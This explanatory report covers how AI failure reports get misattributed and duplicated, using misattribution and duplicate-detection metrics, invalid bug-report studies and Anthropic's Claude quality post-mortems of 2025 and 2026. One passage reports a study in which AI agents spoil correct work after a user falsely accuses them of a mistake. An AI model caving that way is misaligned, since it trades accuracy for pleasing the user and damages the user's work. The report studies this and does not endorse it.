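# Wrong causes and duplicate reports in the tracking of AI failures

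## What a failure report contains and how its cause can be wrong

A failure report is one person's or one outlet's account of something an AI system did wrong. It may be a bug ticket, a forum complaint, a news story or an official filing. Companies and software projects collect these reports in trackers, and a few public databases do the same for harms that reach the news. Whoever keeps a tracker has to work out what caused each failure and which reports describe the same one. The people who file reports can help only a little with either task, because they see a system's output but almost nothing of how it works inside.

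In an invented example, a programmer who uses an AI coding assistant writes to the company behind it: "The model got worse this week. On Monday it fixed my tests. Today it forgot which files it had edited and started over." There is no reason to doubt that the assistant lost track of its edits and started over. It is much less clear that the model got worse, because the model is only one part of what the programmer was using.

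### The layers of an AI service

A fault can lie in any of five layers: the model, the serving system, the harness, the instructions and settings, or the user's setup. A fault in any of these could have caused the problems the programmer had on Thursday.

One possible cause is the model, the large set of numbers that training produces. The company may have switched to a new version on Tuesday and kept the old name, in which case the programmer is right. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a taxonomy of unnoticed measurement failures, lists a silent update by the provider as one way a model's behavior can drift.

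The serving system is the hardware and software that run the trained model and return its output. The same model can give slightly different answers on different machines. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports that the engine that runs the model, the caching and the hardware can all shift the probabilities from which the model picks its next word. The paper describes a tool that samples a service's output repeatedly and raises a flag when the pattern changes. In November 2025 the tool was used to monitor one open model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, at several hosting companies. Nearly every check at DeepInfra triggered a flag, while the service run by Moonshot, the model's creator, was perfectly stable. A month later the tool flagged a change at another host, Parasail, whose team confirmed that a machine had failed and that they had switched hardware providers.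 These results show that a customer can get different answers from a model that nobody has changed, but not that the answers are worse, because the tool doesn't measure quality.

The next part is the harness, the program around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and manages its memory. When a coding session grows too long for the model to read at once, the harness summarizes the earlier part. If an update on Tuesday made the harness leave the list of edited files out of that summary, the assistant would start over on Thursday exactly as the programmer describes, even though the model is the same as on Monday.

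*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied AI agents that spoil correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake, and ran the same models under four harnesses. On one measure of damage, Grok-4.5 scored 27.30% under the Claude Code harness and 43.14% under the OpenCode harness, while GPT-5.6-Sol stayed between 47.9% and 49.9% under all four. A new harness can therefore change a model's results enough to make it look like a different model, or hardly change them at all, and a user has no way of guessing which.

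Instructions are the text that the company puts before every conversation, and settings are adjustable values such as how long the model may reason before it answers. If the company lowers the default reasoning time, the model's work will become hastier even though the model itself has not changed. Complaints like the programmer's led Anthropic to publish post-mortems about its model Claude.

The remaining possible cause is the user's own setup. The project may have doubled in size since Monday, so that the assistant now has to read far more before each answer. *Evaluation Blindness* treats the decline in quality with longer prompts as a kind of drift in its own right. Or the programmer may have installed an extension and forgotten about it. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 705 failures reported by people who run or fine-tune open models on their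 own machines. It attributed 45.7% to the surrounding software and hardware environment and 25.4% to the user's configuration. Those shares don't apply to the programmer, who rents a finished service and has far fewer things to misconfigure, but they show that failures reported as "the model doesn't work" often have little to do with the model.

Some failures can't be clearly blamed on either the model or the harness alone. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 255 bugs that appear only when the model behaves in a particular way and the harness then handles that behavior badly.

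Someone has to compare records from a good run and a bad one to tell the layers apart. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) has a table of what to compare. If a test score changes unexpectedly, engineers should compare the test items, the length limits, the prompt template, the harness and the settings that govern how the model picks words. If output differs between runs that should match, they should compare the model revision, the engine version, the state of the cache and the numerical precision, among other things. The programmer has none of these records for Monday or Thursday, but the company may have kept them.

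### Symptom, claimed cause and established cause

The complaint combines a symptom and a claimed cause, which a tracker should store separately. The symptom, which the programmer observed, is that the assistant forgot its edits and started over. The claimed cause is that the model got worse. Such explanations come from reporters, companies and the AI systems themselves, but many reporters offer none. In Chen and colleagues' collection, 80 of the 255 reports (31%) described only the symptom and made no claim about what needed repair.

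An established cause needs better support, which can be logs, an experiment, a fix that worked or a formal investigation. If the company's engineers restore last week's harness for a randomly chosen half of their users, and the forgetting stops only for that half, the evidence that the harness change caused it is about as strong as it can be. A fix that worked is often weaker evidence. If the engineers restore the old harness, restart the servers and edit the instructions in one night, and the complaints stop, they won't know which change solved the problem.

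A claimed cause is a misattribution when it conflicts with the established cause. Applying this definition takes some judgment, because many people say "the model" when they mean the whole product, much as people say "the internet is down" when their router is broken. Taking every such phrase literally will produce a higher count of misattributions than reading it loosely, so the people who maintain a tracker need to choose one reading before they start counting.

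### Four kinds of error

In the harness story, the failure is real but the programmer blames the wrong layer. This is the mildest of the four errors, because there is still a fault to fix and the report helps someone find it.

A second possibility is that the system is behaving as designed. The company may have decided that the assistant should reread the whole project before each session to prevent mistakes, which looks to the programmer like starting over. Tracker staff tend to close such reports as "not a bug", which is true in a narrow sense. But an intended design can still be bad, and a tracker with no place to record this will lose a useful complaint.

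The system may also not have changed at all. An AI system succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, so a user can have a bad week by chance. If an unchanged assistant succeeds on 80% of tasks, each user gives it five tasks a week, and the outcomes are independent, about 6% of users will see at least three failures in any given week. With 100,000 users, that is nearly 6,000 people who could sincerely report a decline that didn't happen. Users change as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that people judged unchanged models more harshly over time.

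Finally, AI may have played no part in the failure. A colleague's script overwrote the programmer's files on Wednesday night, and the assistant reasonably redid the work when it found the old versions on Thursday. This problem is worse in public databases, since the AI Incident Database includes *alleged* harms in which an AI system is "implicated", which is a weaker requirement than having caused them.

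### The misattribution rate

How often are claimed causes wrong? The natural measure is the misattribution rate:

misattribution rate = wrong claims ÷ claims whose cause someone later established

Suppose a tracker holds 100 reports, and 40 of them name a cause. Someone later establishes what happened in 20 of those 40, and 9 of the 20 named causes turn out to be wrong. The error rate among the checked causes is 45%.

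Dividing the 9 wrong claims by all 100 reports understates the error rate, because 60 reports made no claim and another 20 made claims that nobody checked. Dividing by the 40 reports that made claims still counts the 20 unchecked claims as correct. The true share of wrong claims among those 40 could be anywhere from 22.5% (9 claims) to 72.5% (29 claims), depending on how many of the unchecked ones are wrong.

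One could assume that the unchecked claims resemble the 20 checked ones only if someone had picked the 20 at random, and nobody does that. Engineers check what they can, such as a crash that left an error message, but a vague decline in quality leaves them nothing to examine. They investigate a fault that affects thousands of customers, and may publish a post-mortem, while a customer who alone is affected gets a form reply. The claim that "nothing changed" is especially hard to establish because engineers have to rule out a change in every layer.

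Researchers also filter the reports they study. Yu and colleagues began with 5,302 GitHub tickets and kept only the 705 in which they could confirm a definite failure. That was sensible for a study of failures, but nobody can tell from their data how many users complained when nothing was wrong. Chen and colleagues began with 11,288 tickets and kept only the 3,037 that had enough discussion or a linked code change, before reading any to find the bugs they wanted.

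The resulting bias can go either way. Investigators are drawn to puzzling failures, where reporters probably guess wrong more often, and this raises the measured rate. Easy cases, where the reporter pasted in the error message and read it correctly, get quick answers and lower the rate. Without knowing the mix, we can't generalize the 45% beyond those 20 claims.

The rate also depends on whether claims are counted by report or by fault. Suppose 6 of the 9 wrong claims came from people who hit the same harness bug and blamed the model, while the other 14 checked claims concern 14 different faults. Counted by report, 9 of 20 are wrong, or 45%. Counted by fault, 4 of 15 are wrong, or 27%. Merging the duplicates lowers the rate even though no diagnosis has changed.

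### Three meanings of "duplicate"

People use "duplicate" for at least three relations between reports, which the harness bug can illustrate. If the programmer and a teammate both report the failure that afternoon on their project, their reports describe the same event. If a stranger at another firm runs into the bug a day later, that report describes a different event caused by the same fault. If a third customer's assistant also forgets its edits, but because she set its memory limit too low, her report describes the same symptom caused by a different fault.

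Software trackers focus mostly on faults, because those are what developers repair. Bettenburg, Premraj and colleagues (2008), in *Duplicate Bug Reports Considered Harmful... Really?*, count reports as duplicates if they concern the same failure (what went wrong when the program ran) or the same defect (the error in the code). *Debt-Prone Bugs* (2017) likewise separates duplicates that describe one failure twice from those that describe different failures with one root cause. The bug guide for Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, tells volunteers to look for the same root cause. *PROBE* (2026), a study of bug-finding by coding agents, has the strictest wording. It counts two records as a match only if a single fix resolves both because they are the same flaw, so two different flaws in the same function don't match.

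The event is the more natural unit for a database of harms. However, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsettled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

Wording is a poor guide to whether two reports describe the same defect. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) gives an example from a building-model viewer. According to one description, users can clear measurements only with the "Clear All" button. According to the other, the cause is a style rule that makes each measurement's own delete button unreachable. The two share almost no vocabulary, but they describe the same defect, the first as a user sees it and the second as it appears in the code. Conversely, reports with identical wording may not be duplicates. Bettenburg and colleagues found 55 reports with identical text,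 titled "4.0 Porting Guide", of which developers had marked just one as a duplicate. The reporters had filed them against different components to reach different teams.

### False merges and false splits

When identifying duplicates, a tracker can mistakenly treat two different faults or events as one (a false merge) or one fault or event as several (a false split).

AgileConnection's *When Testers Should Consider a Bug a Duplicate* gives an example of the harm a false merge can cause. Five tests fail, apparently all because one module extracts grades incorrectly, so a tester could close four of the five reports as duplicates. But if the developers also broke the part that extracts Social Security numbers, that second error may go unfixed because its report is closed.

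False splits waste effort because two developers may work on the same bug, or one may look for a bug that no longer exists. *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?* (2021) found that about 29% of the non-reproducible bugs it examined were duplicates of bugs already fixed.

False merges are usually harder to undo than missed duplicates. Ubuntu's kernel team, which maintains the core of the operating system, found that similar-looking bugs can have different root causes even when the hardware differs only by a small revision. Once many reporters have commented on one ticket, somebody has to sort out whose evidence belongs to which bug. The team therefore keeps reports separate until a kernel developer confirms that they match. This seems right for diagnosis, but anyone who counts that tracker's open tickets as faults will overcount them.

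False merges lower a tracker's precision, which is the share of the pairs it links that are true duplicates. False splits lower its recall, which is the share of all true duplicate pairs that it links. Suppose reports A, B and C come from the harness bug, and D and E from a faulty model update. The true duplicate pairs are then AB, AC, BC and DE. A tracker that links only AB and DE has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. A tracker that puts all five reports into one ticket links ten pairs, four of them correctly, so its precision is 40% and its recall is 100%.

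Studies of search tools often define recall a little differently. In *An Approach to Detecting Duplicate Bug Reports*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues give a human reviewer a short list of likely matches for each new report. They define recall as the share of duplicate reports whose correct match is on the list. A longer list can raise recall but never lower it, and it gives the reviewer more to read, so recall means little unless the length of the list is also given.

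### Annotator agreement

All of these measures assume that somebody knows the right answer. In practice, people usually decide the answer by reading reports and assigning labels. One way to check the labels is to have two people assign them separately and see whether they agree.

Raw agreement can make annotators seem more consistent than they are. Suppose two annotators sort 100 reports into "model fault" and "other", and agree on 80. If each uses both labels half the time, they would be expected to agree on 50 by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, which is respectable. Now suppose each annotator answers "other" 90 times out of 100. The agreement expected by chance rises to 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so the same 80 agreements give a kappa of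 about −0.11. In this case, all 80 agreements are on "other" and none are on "model fault".

Yu and colleagues report a kappa above 0.92 for their labels of symptom, root cause and stage of use, which means that two annotators reading the same GitHub thread nearly always chose the same category. But if the users and developers in a thread had settled on the wrong cause, both annotators could easily have copied it down.

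## Ordinary software: how many bug reports are not bugs

Open-source projects have kept public bug trackers for decades, and researchers have reviewed them to see how many reports describe actual bugs. The results are a useful baseline for AI because ordinary software is easier to diagnose. It usually does the same thing each time it runs, and its developers can read the code.

### Reports filed as bugs

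In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) examined 7,401 reports from five open-source Java projects. Developers had closed all of these reports as fixed, so each had led to some change. Herzig read every report and its comments, checked the code change if the type was still unclear, and classified the report as a bug fix, a new feature, an improvement, a documentation fix, a code reorganization or something else. Just then relabeled the 3,093 reports that Herzig thought had the wrong type, without seeing Herzig's choices, and the two resolved their 340 disagreements together. The inspections took 725 hours.

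Of the reports that people had filed as bugs, 33.8% were not bugs: 3.9% were feature requests, 9.0% were improvements, 5.1% concerned documentation, 2.8% were code reorganizations, and 13.0% were other tasks such as cleaning up code or working on tests. People made the opposite mistake less often, as only 2.8% of the reports filed as feature requests were bugs.

Nobody rechecked the reports that Herzig had judged correctly filed, so the authors call their rates a lower bound. But some of their rules raise those rates. Under one rule, a change that brings an existing feature into line with its documentation is an improvement, though many developers would call it a bug fix. The authors accept that different rules would give different results.

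Researchers often judge how error-prone a file is by counting the bug reports whose fixes touched it, so the wrong labels also affect these judgments. On average, 39% of the files with at least one such report had none left after the relabeling, with 21% in one project and 70% in another. Herzig and colleagues say these files never had a bug, which is a little strong, since a file can contain a bug that nobody has reported.

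The original labels came from the reporters. Many trackers select "bug" by default, and developers rarely correct the type once they have fixed the problem. Some of the 33.8% may therefore be mislabeled only because the reporter left the default unchanged. The available types matter too. In the two projects that used Bugzilla, which by default offers "feature request" as the only alternative to "bug", 57% and 60% of the feature requests had the wrong type. The share was never above 9% in the three projects that used Jira, which has more categories.

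### Reports that developers reject

Herzig and colleagues looked only at fixed reports, so they left out all the reports that developers had rejected. For Eclipse, a programming environment, about 22% of 121,855 reports were invalid, according to *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports* (Gön, Dinç and colleagues, 2026), which takes the figure from *Chaff from the wheat* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2020). Developers decide whether a report is valid when they sort incoming reports. They know the code, but they also have an interest in closing tickets.

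The meaning of "invalid" is not always clear. In 2008 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, defined it as a problem that is not a bug, or not a bug in Mozilla, and had a separate label for problems that nobody could reproduce. Its "won't fix" label covered both real bugs that would never be fixed and features that reporters had mistaken for bugs. According to one Eclipse team's guide, *Incomplete Bug Report*, the team may close a report as invalid if it lacks information and the team thinks it isn't a bug. However, *Categorizing Bugs with Social Networks* (2013) describes Eclipse as leaving incomplete reports open. An Eclipse report marked invalid may therefore be mistaken or may only lack information.

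The share of bug reports that are invalid varies a lot between projects. Laiq, Ali and colleagues (2022) found in *Early Identification of Invalid Bug Reports in Industrial Settings* that about 15% of reports at one company were invalid, and that these took about as long to resolve as valid ones. In *IssueLighter*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judged 49.4% of 520 recent reports from three Python projects (pandas, scikit-learn and mypy) to be invalid. Two of the researchers labelled the reports by checking whether the maintainers had accepted each one's main claim. They had first removed duplicates and the maintainers' own reports. Maintainers presumably file few mistaken reports, so removing theirs probably raised the invalid share.

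Two results come from software used to build AI. Ran and colleagues cite a rate of 41.7% for deep learning compilers, which translate neural networks into code that a particular chip can run. *On Reporting Performance and Accuracy Bugs for Deep Learning Frameworks* (2022) examined 664 reports of low speed or poor accuracy in ten frameworks, most of which revealed no actual bug. These reports are probably the closest older equivalent to complaints that "the model got worse", although they came from developers who could read the code.

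Many rejected reports describe software that works as its designers intended. *Creating an invalid defect classification model using text mining on server development* (Su, Luarn and colleagues, 2017) found that 45% of invalid defects were "working as designed", according to Gön and colleagues. They don't say who applied that label. In a tracker where 22% of reports were invalid, 45% of the invalid reports would be about 10% of all reports.

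Developers also reject real bugs, so a rejection needs checking like any other claim. Gön and colleagues drew a random sample of 302 reports that the makers of the Brave web browser had closed under labels such as "invalid", "won't fix" and "works for me". They reread the reports and judged that 60 (20%) described real defects that needed a code change. They could not reach a conclusion on another 23. One of these was a report from February 2022 that certain menu items should end in an ellipsis. Nobody answered it until September 2024, when a contributor wrote that Brave had dropped the feature. In their own sample, Ran and colleagues disputed four of the maintainers' decisions, and the maintainers conceded all four.

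### Wrong type, invalid report and wrong cause

A report can have the wrong type and the right cause, so none of these figures is a misattribution rate. One Jackrabbit report, filed as a bug, warned that fetching a lot of data at once from an Oracle database could use too much memory. Oracle's driver was setting aside a large buffer, and the developers wrote a new algorithm that needed less memory. Herzig and Just relabeled the report as an improvement because the program contained no defect, so it counts toward the 33.8% even though the reporter diagnosed the problem correctly.

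None of these studies counted valid bug reports that name the wrong cause. For example, someone might report a crash and blame the part of the program that reads files, and the developers might then find the error in the part that stores them. The report would still be correctly classified as a bug. The misattribution rate for ordinary software could therefore be higher or lower than any of the numbers above.

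### Seven causes of invalid reports

The reasons for rejection are more relevant to the question of cause. Gön and colleagues merged the categories from five earlier studies into seven causes, then assigned one cause to each of the 188 Brave reports in their sample that fit any of them. The AI examples below are invented.

The largest group, with 48 reports, was "working as designed". A Brave user complained that the browser had to restart after every update, and a maintainer replied that this was expected. Similarly, an AI user might report that a coding assistant keeps asking permission before it deletes files, when the company built it to do that. Feature requests came next, with 41 reports. A user who reports as a bug that a chatbot has forgotten last week's conversation is requesting a feature if the product has never had a memory.

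Another 35 reports could not be reproduced, such as a crash on Brave's ads page that the team could not pursue without more information. The AI equivalent is a bizarre answer that the user didn't save and the company's staff can't get the chatbot to repeat. This category is less informative for AI than for ordinary software. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of producing a fault, staff who try 20 times have a 36% chance of never seeing it.

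In 20 cases, an external system caused the problem. An icon disappeared from Brave's notifications after a macOS update, and the maintainers traced this to Chromium, the browser code on which Brave is built. Similarly, an assistant may fail to find a meeting because the calendar company's servers are down, which looks to the user like the assistant's mistake. In 19 more cases, the user's configuration caused the problem. One Mac user couldn't see the browser's tabs in full-screen mode because a setting was off. Similarly, a developer might cap a model's answers at 100 words and then complain that it stops mid-sentence.

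Thirteen reports were questions, such as what format Brave uses to store dates. An AI equivalent is a customer opening a ticket to ask which model is answering. The last 12 were "wrong version" reports, which described real bugs that a newer release had already fixed. Similarly, someone who hasn't updated a coding assistant since spring could easily report a fault that its developers fixed in June.

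Only two of the causes, external systems and faulty configuration, involve a real failure that the user attributed to the wrong layer. Together they account for 39 of the 188 reports, or 21%. In another 48 reports, the user mistook a design decision for a defect. The wrong-version reports are hardly misattributions, because those users were right about the software they were running. Reports that asked a question are not misattributions either, because they contain no claim that could be wrong.

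### Assigning the causes automatically

Reading reports by hand is slow, and researchers have been trying to automate it for years. Long, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Software Bug Reports*, reviewed 204 studies that applied machine learning to bug reports and found that sorting them into categories was the most popular task. Researchers commonly score such sorting with F1, which combines precision and recall. Here the two measures concern reports placed in a category, not pairs of linked duplicates:

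F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A system with 90% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of only 18%, even though the average of the two is 50%.

Gön and colleagues gave six language models from early 2026 the title and text of each of the 188 Brave reports and asked which of the seven causes applied. They also tested two of the models with similar past reports and pages from Brave's wiki, and tested the same two with web search, for a total of ten setups.

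| Cause | Reports | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working as designed | 48 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Feature request | 41 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Non-reproducible | 35 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| External system | 20 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Faulty configuration | 19 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Question | 13 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Wrong version | 12 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

The best overall result was a weighted F1 of 0.66, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the past reports and wiki pages. The weighted score counts each category in proportion to its number of reports. The same setup scored 0.00 on the "wrong version" category because it identified none of the 12 reports, but these are only 6% of the sample, so they barely affect the weighted score. If every category counts equally, the score falls to 0.58.

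Human annotators also found the task hard, with a kappa of 0.57, well below the values in the other studies here. Some of the models' errors are probably cases that two people would also disagree on. There are also so few wrong-version reports that a single one can move that score by several points.

Still, it makes sense that wrong version comes last. A non-reproducible report often lacks the steps that led to the failure, and a model can detect that they are missing. A wrong-version report looks like any other good bug report because it describes a real bug. It is invalid because the bug is already fixed in a release that the reporter doesn't have and probably doesn't know about. Stronger models have come out since this test, but they can't learn about the fix from a report that doesn't mention it.

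In November 2023, a user reported a problem with the spacing around a sidebar button in Brave. Without outside information, a model attributed the slightly uneven spacing to a deliberate design choice, but it was a bug that the maintainers had already fixed. A model with web search found a release containing the fix. However, it searched the web of 2026, which may include pages about the fix written after the user filed the report. Gön and colleagues therefore treat their web search results as an upper bound.

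Ran and colleagues' system can run the software. It installs the version the user had, tries to reproduce the reported failure, and then checks whether the failure is gone in the latest version. With OpenAI's GPT-5, it reached an F1 of 96.0% at separating invalid reports from valid ones. The same model working from the text alone had a precision of 89.7% but a recall of 63.8%, for an F1 of 74.5%. (These scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.66, because choosing between valid and invalid is easier than choosing one cause out of seven.) Without the list of causes and the separate procedure for each type of report, the system's F1 fell to 69.8%, below the text-only result, even though it could still run code. The full system costs about 4.5 cents and takes about two minutes per report.

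This method requires running the version that the user had. Anyone can download and run an old release of mypy, but a customer of a hosted AI service usually can't run last month's model, serving system and instructions. Only the company can carry out the test, and only if it has kept them.

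## Two waves of complaints about Claude, 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, and again in March 2026, many users said that Claude had become worse. Both times Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, searched its own records and eventually published a post-mortem that confirmed the decline and traced it to three separate faults. None of the six faults was in the trained model, which many users had blamed.

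### August and September 2025

The first complaints came in early August 2025. Anthropic couldn't tell them from the usual variation in feedback, and it began to investigate only late in the month, when they had become more frequent and persistent. By August 30 it had announced that a faulty update to its serving software had degraded Opus 4.1, a large version of Claude, for 56.5 hours, and that Opus 4 had the same problem. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called this notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. On September 9 Anthropic announced two more bugs, in the medium-sized Sonnet 4 and the small Haiku 3.5, in a log on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025). It published a full account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), on September 17.

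| Fault | Began | Ended | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Fix deployed September 4, in place everywhere by September 18 | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | August 28 (Opus), September 2 (Sonnet) | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Most likely word dropped | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both) | September 4 (Haiku), September 12 (Opus) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

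All three faults were in the serving system, which is unusually complicated. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and sells access both directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

The routing fault involved the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. Anthropic was preparing some servers to run Sonnet 4 with a window of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). On August 5, its routing software began sending some short requests to those servers, which answered them less well. Anthropic doesn't explain why servers built for long texts should do worse on short ones. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, the way the system spreads requests across servers, accidentally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers.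 In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

The fault affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a server that had answered one request usually got the follow-up messages too, so one programmer could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed none. Among customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud, the fault affected less than 0.0004% of requests. Anthropic doesn't say how many bad answers an affected user typically received, so the 30% could include many people who lost a single message and some who lost days of work.

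Corrupted output was easier to recognize. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the serving software picks one. On August 25 Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers, and a feature meant to speed them up occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The dates and models match the 56.5 hours that Anthropic had announced in August. Anthropic apparently removed the fault from Opus on August 28 and from Sonnet 4 five days later.

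The fault in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, also affected the choice of the next token. To avoid nonsense, the serving software ignores very unlikely tokens. It ranks the candidates, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold (typically 0.99 or 0.999), and picks among those at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Sorting a long list spread over dozens of chips is slow, so Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most likely candidates. It can make mistakes about the least likely tokens, but these hardly matter. For certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, however, the compiler fault could make it lose the most likely token.

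For example, suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 90%, "a" 6% and "Lyon" 4% after "The capital of France is". If "Paris" drops off the list, the software chooses between the other two and writes "Lyon" 40% of the time, even though the model's probabilities were fine.

Anthropic's engineers had met a related problem in December 2024, when they noticed that the TPUs sometimes dropped the most likely token with the randomness setting at zero. They added a workaround and later found that the model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers but the compiler converted some of the steps to 32 bits, so the two sets of steps could disagree about which token was most likely. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the only cause. But the workaround had also been hiding the fault in approximate top-k, which they had missed despite having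 full access to the code.

This fault was hard to pin down. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the behavior changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. They confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, they relied on user reports that fitted the pattern. They never reproduced it in Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution. The cause is therefore established for Haiku 3.5 but only plausible for the other two models. Anthropic then switched to an exact but slightly slower method of ranking tokens.

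### Why three faults looked like one decline

For a few days in late August, all three faults were active at once. They affected different models on different hardware, with different symptoms, and many customers saw none of them. The reports contradicted one another, and Anthropic says the result looked like random, inconsistent degradation. Filing every report under "Claude got worse" would have been a false merge of three faults, and whoever fixed the first would have had a reason to close the ticket. Something similar happened in public when the status log listed two issues as resolved on September 9, and three days later Anthropic said one of them had also affected Opus 3.

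Anthropic admits that its tests should have caught the problem earlier. Before releasing a change to everyone, the company runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the model by hand, and gives the new version to a small group of users. None of these checks caught what users were describing. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result can miss it.

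Averages also hide a fault that severely affects a few people. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally succeeds on 80% of tasks, but on only 50% when it runs on the wrong kind of server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall success rate falls from 80% to 79.76%, a change no ordinary test would detect. Even if 16% do, it falls only to 75.2%. But a user stuck on the wrong server sees the failure rate rise from 20% to 50%. Those users had much better evidence of a fault than Anthropic had from its averages, though they couldn't tell what the fault was.

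Privacy rules made it harder to use that evidence. Anthropic restricts engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't look at the bad answers people were complaining about. They also had no good way to match complaints with recent changes. When negative reports jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic has since promised to use more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems customers use.

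### March and April 2026

The second wave centered on Claude Code, and this time the serving system worked correctly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, describes three changes to the product around the model. These changes also affected the related products Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not customers who sent requests to the model directly through Anthropic's API.

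| Change | Active | Layer | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Settings | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning discarded on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Harness | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Instructions | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The effort setting controls how long Claude reasons before it acts. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default to high. Some users complained that Claude thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and that it used up their allowance. Anthropic made medium the default after its tests showed that medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic tried to make the setting more visible, but most people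 stayed on medium. On April 7 it reversed the decision, which it now calls the wrong tradeoff.

The software was working as designed throughout, yet the complaints were correct and led to a change.

The caching bug involved the way Claude Code avoids reprocessing a conversation. Claude Code sends the whole conversation back to the model with every new message, including Claude's earlier reasoning, so that the model can see why it made each edit. The service keeps a processed copy, and if the next request begins with the same text, it processes only what is new. If the user is away for more than an hour, the service deletes the copy and has to process everything again when the user returns. In an extreme case, a conversation of 900,000 tokens, the first message after the break could use a significant part of the user's limit, according to a comment by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code,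 reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*.

Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to resume a conversation after a break by clearing old reasoning once, when the user returned. A bug made the harness clear it again on every later turn, keeping only the latest piece. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, the harness cleared the reasoning for that task too. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

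The same bug probably also caused a seemingly unrelated complaint, that users' limits drained faster than expected. Each time the harness removed some reasoning, the new request no longer matched the cached copy, so the service had to process old text again and counted it against the user's limit. If a conversation holds 200,000 tokens and the user sends ten short follow-ups, with the whole conversation missing the cache each time, the service processes about two million tokens, when it should have processed the old text only once. Anthropic says it believes this is why limits drained faster, which is more tentative than its explanation of the forgetting.

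Anyone sorting these reports by symptom would have put forgetfulness under quality and usage limits that drained too fast under billing, and so sent a single problem to two different teams.

Anthropic seems to have missed the connection for a while. On April 12 a user complained about a paid plan's limit in the thread *Pro Max 5x quota exhausted in 1.5 hours despite moderate usage* (cmaster11, 2026). Cherny replied the same day that a leading cause was the usage from resuming long conversations after a break, and that his team had ruled out other faults in the harness. Yet Anthropic had fixed the caching bug two days earlier, and eleven days later it blamed that bug for the draining limits. Both explanations can be partly right, because a long break triggers the ordinary usage as well as the bug, but Cherny had in effect told users that the product was working normally.

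Nobody caught the bug by monitoring the cache, which is a little surprising. In February a Claude Code engineer, quoted by Willison (2026), had said that the team runs alerts on the share of requests that find a saved copy and treats a low share as an incident. Perhaps too few conversations had gone idle for an hour to noticeably lower the overall share.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write a lot, it added the length limit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. The new line told the model to write at most 25 words between actions and at most 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks and found no harm. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. On one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored about 3% lower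 with the line. The engineers removed it on April 20, four days after it went live.

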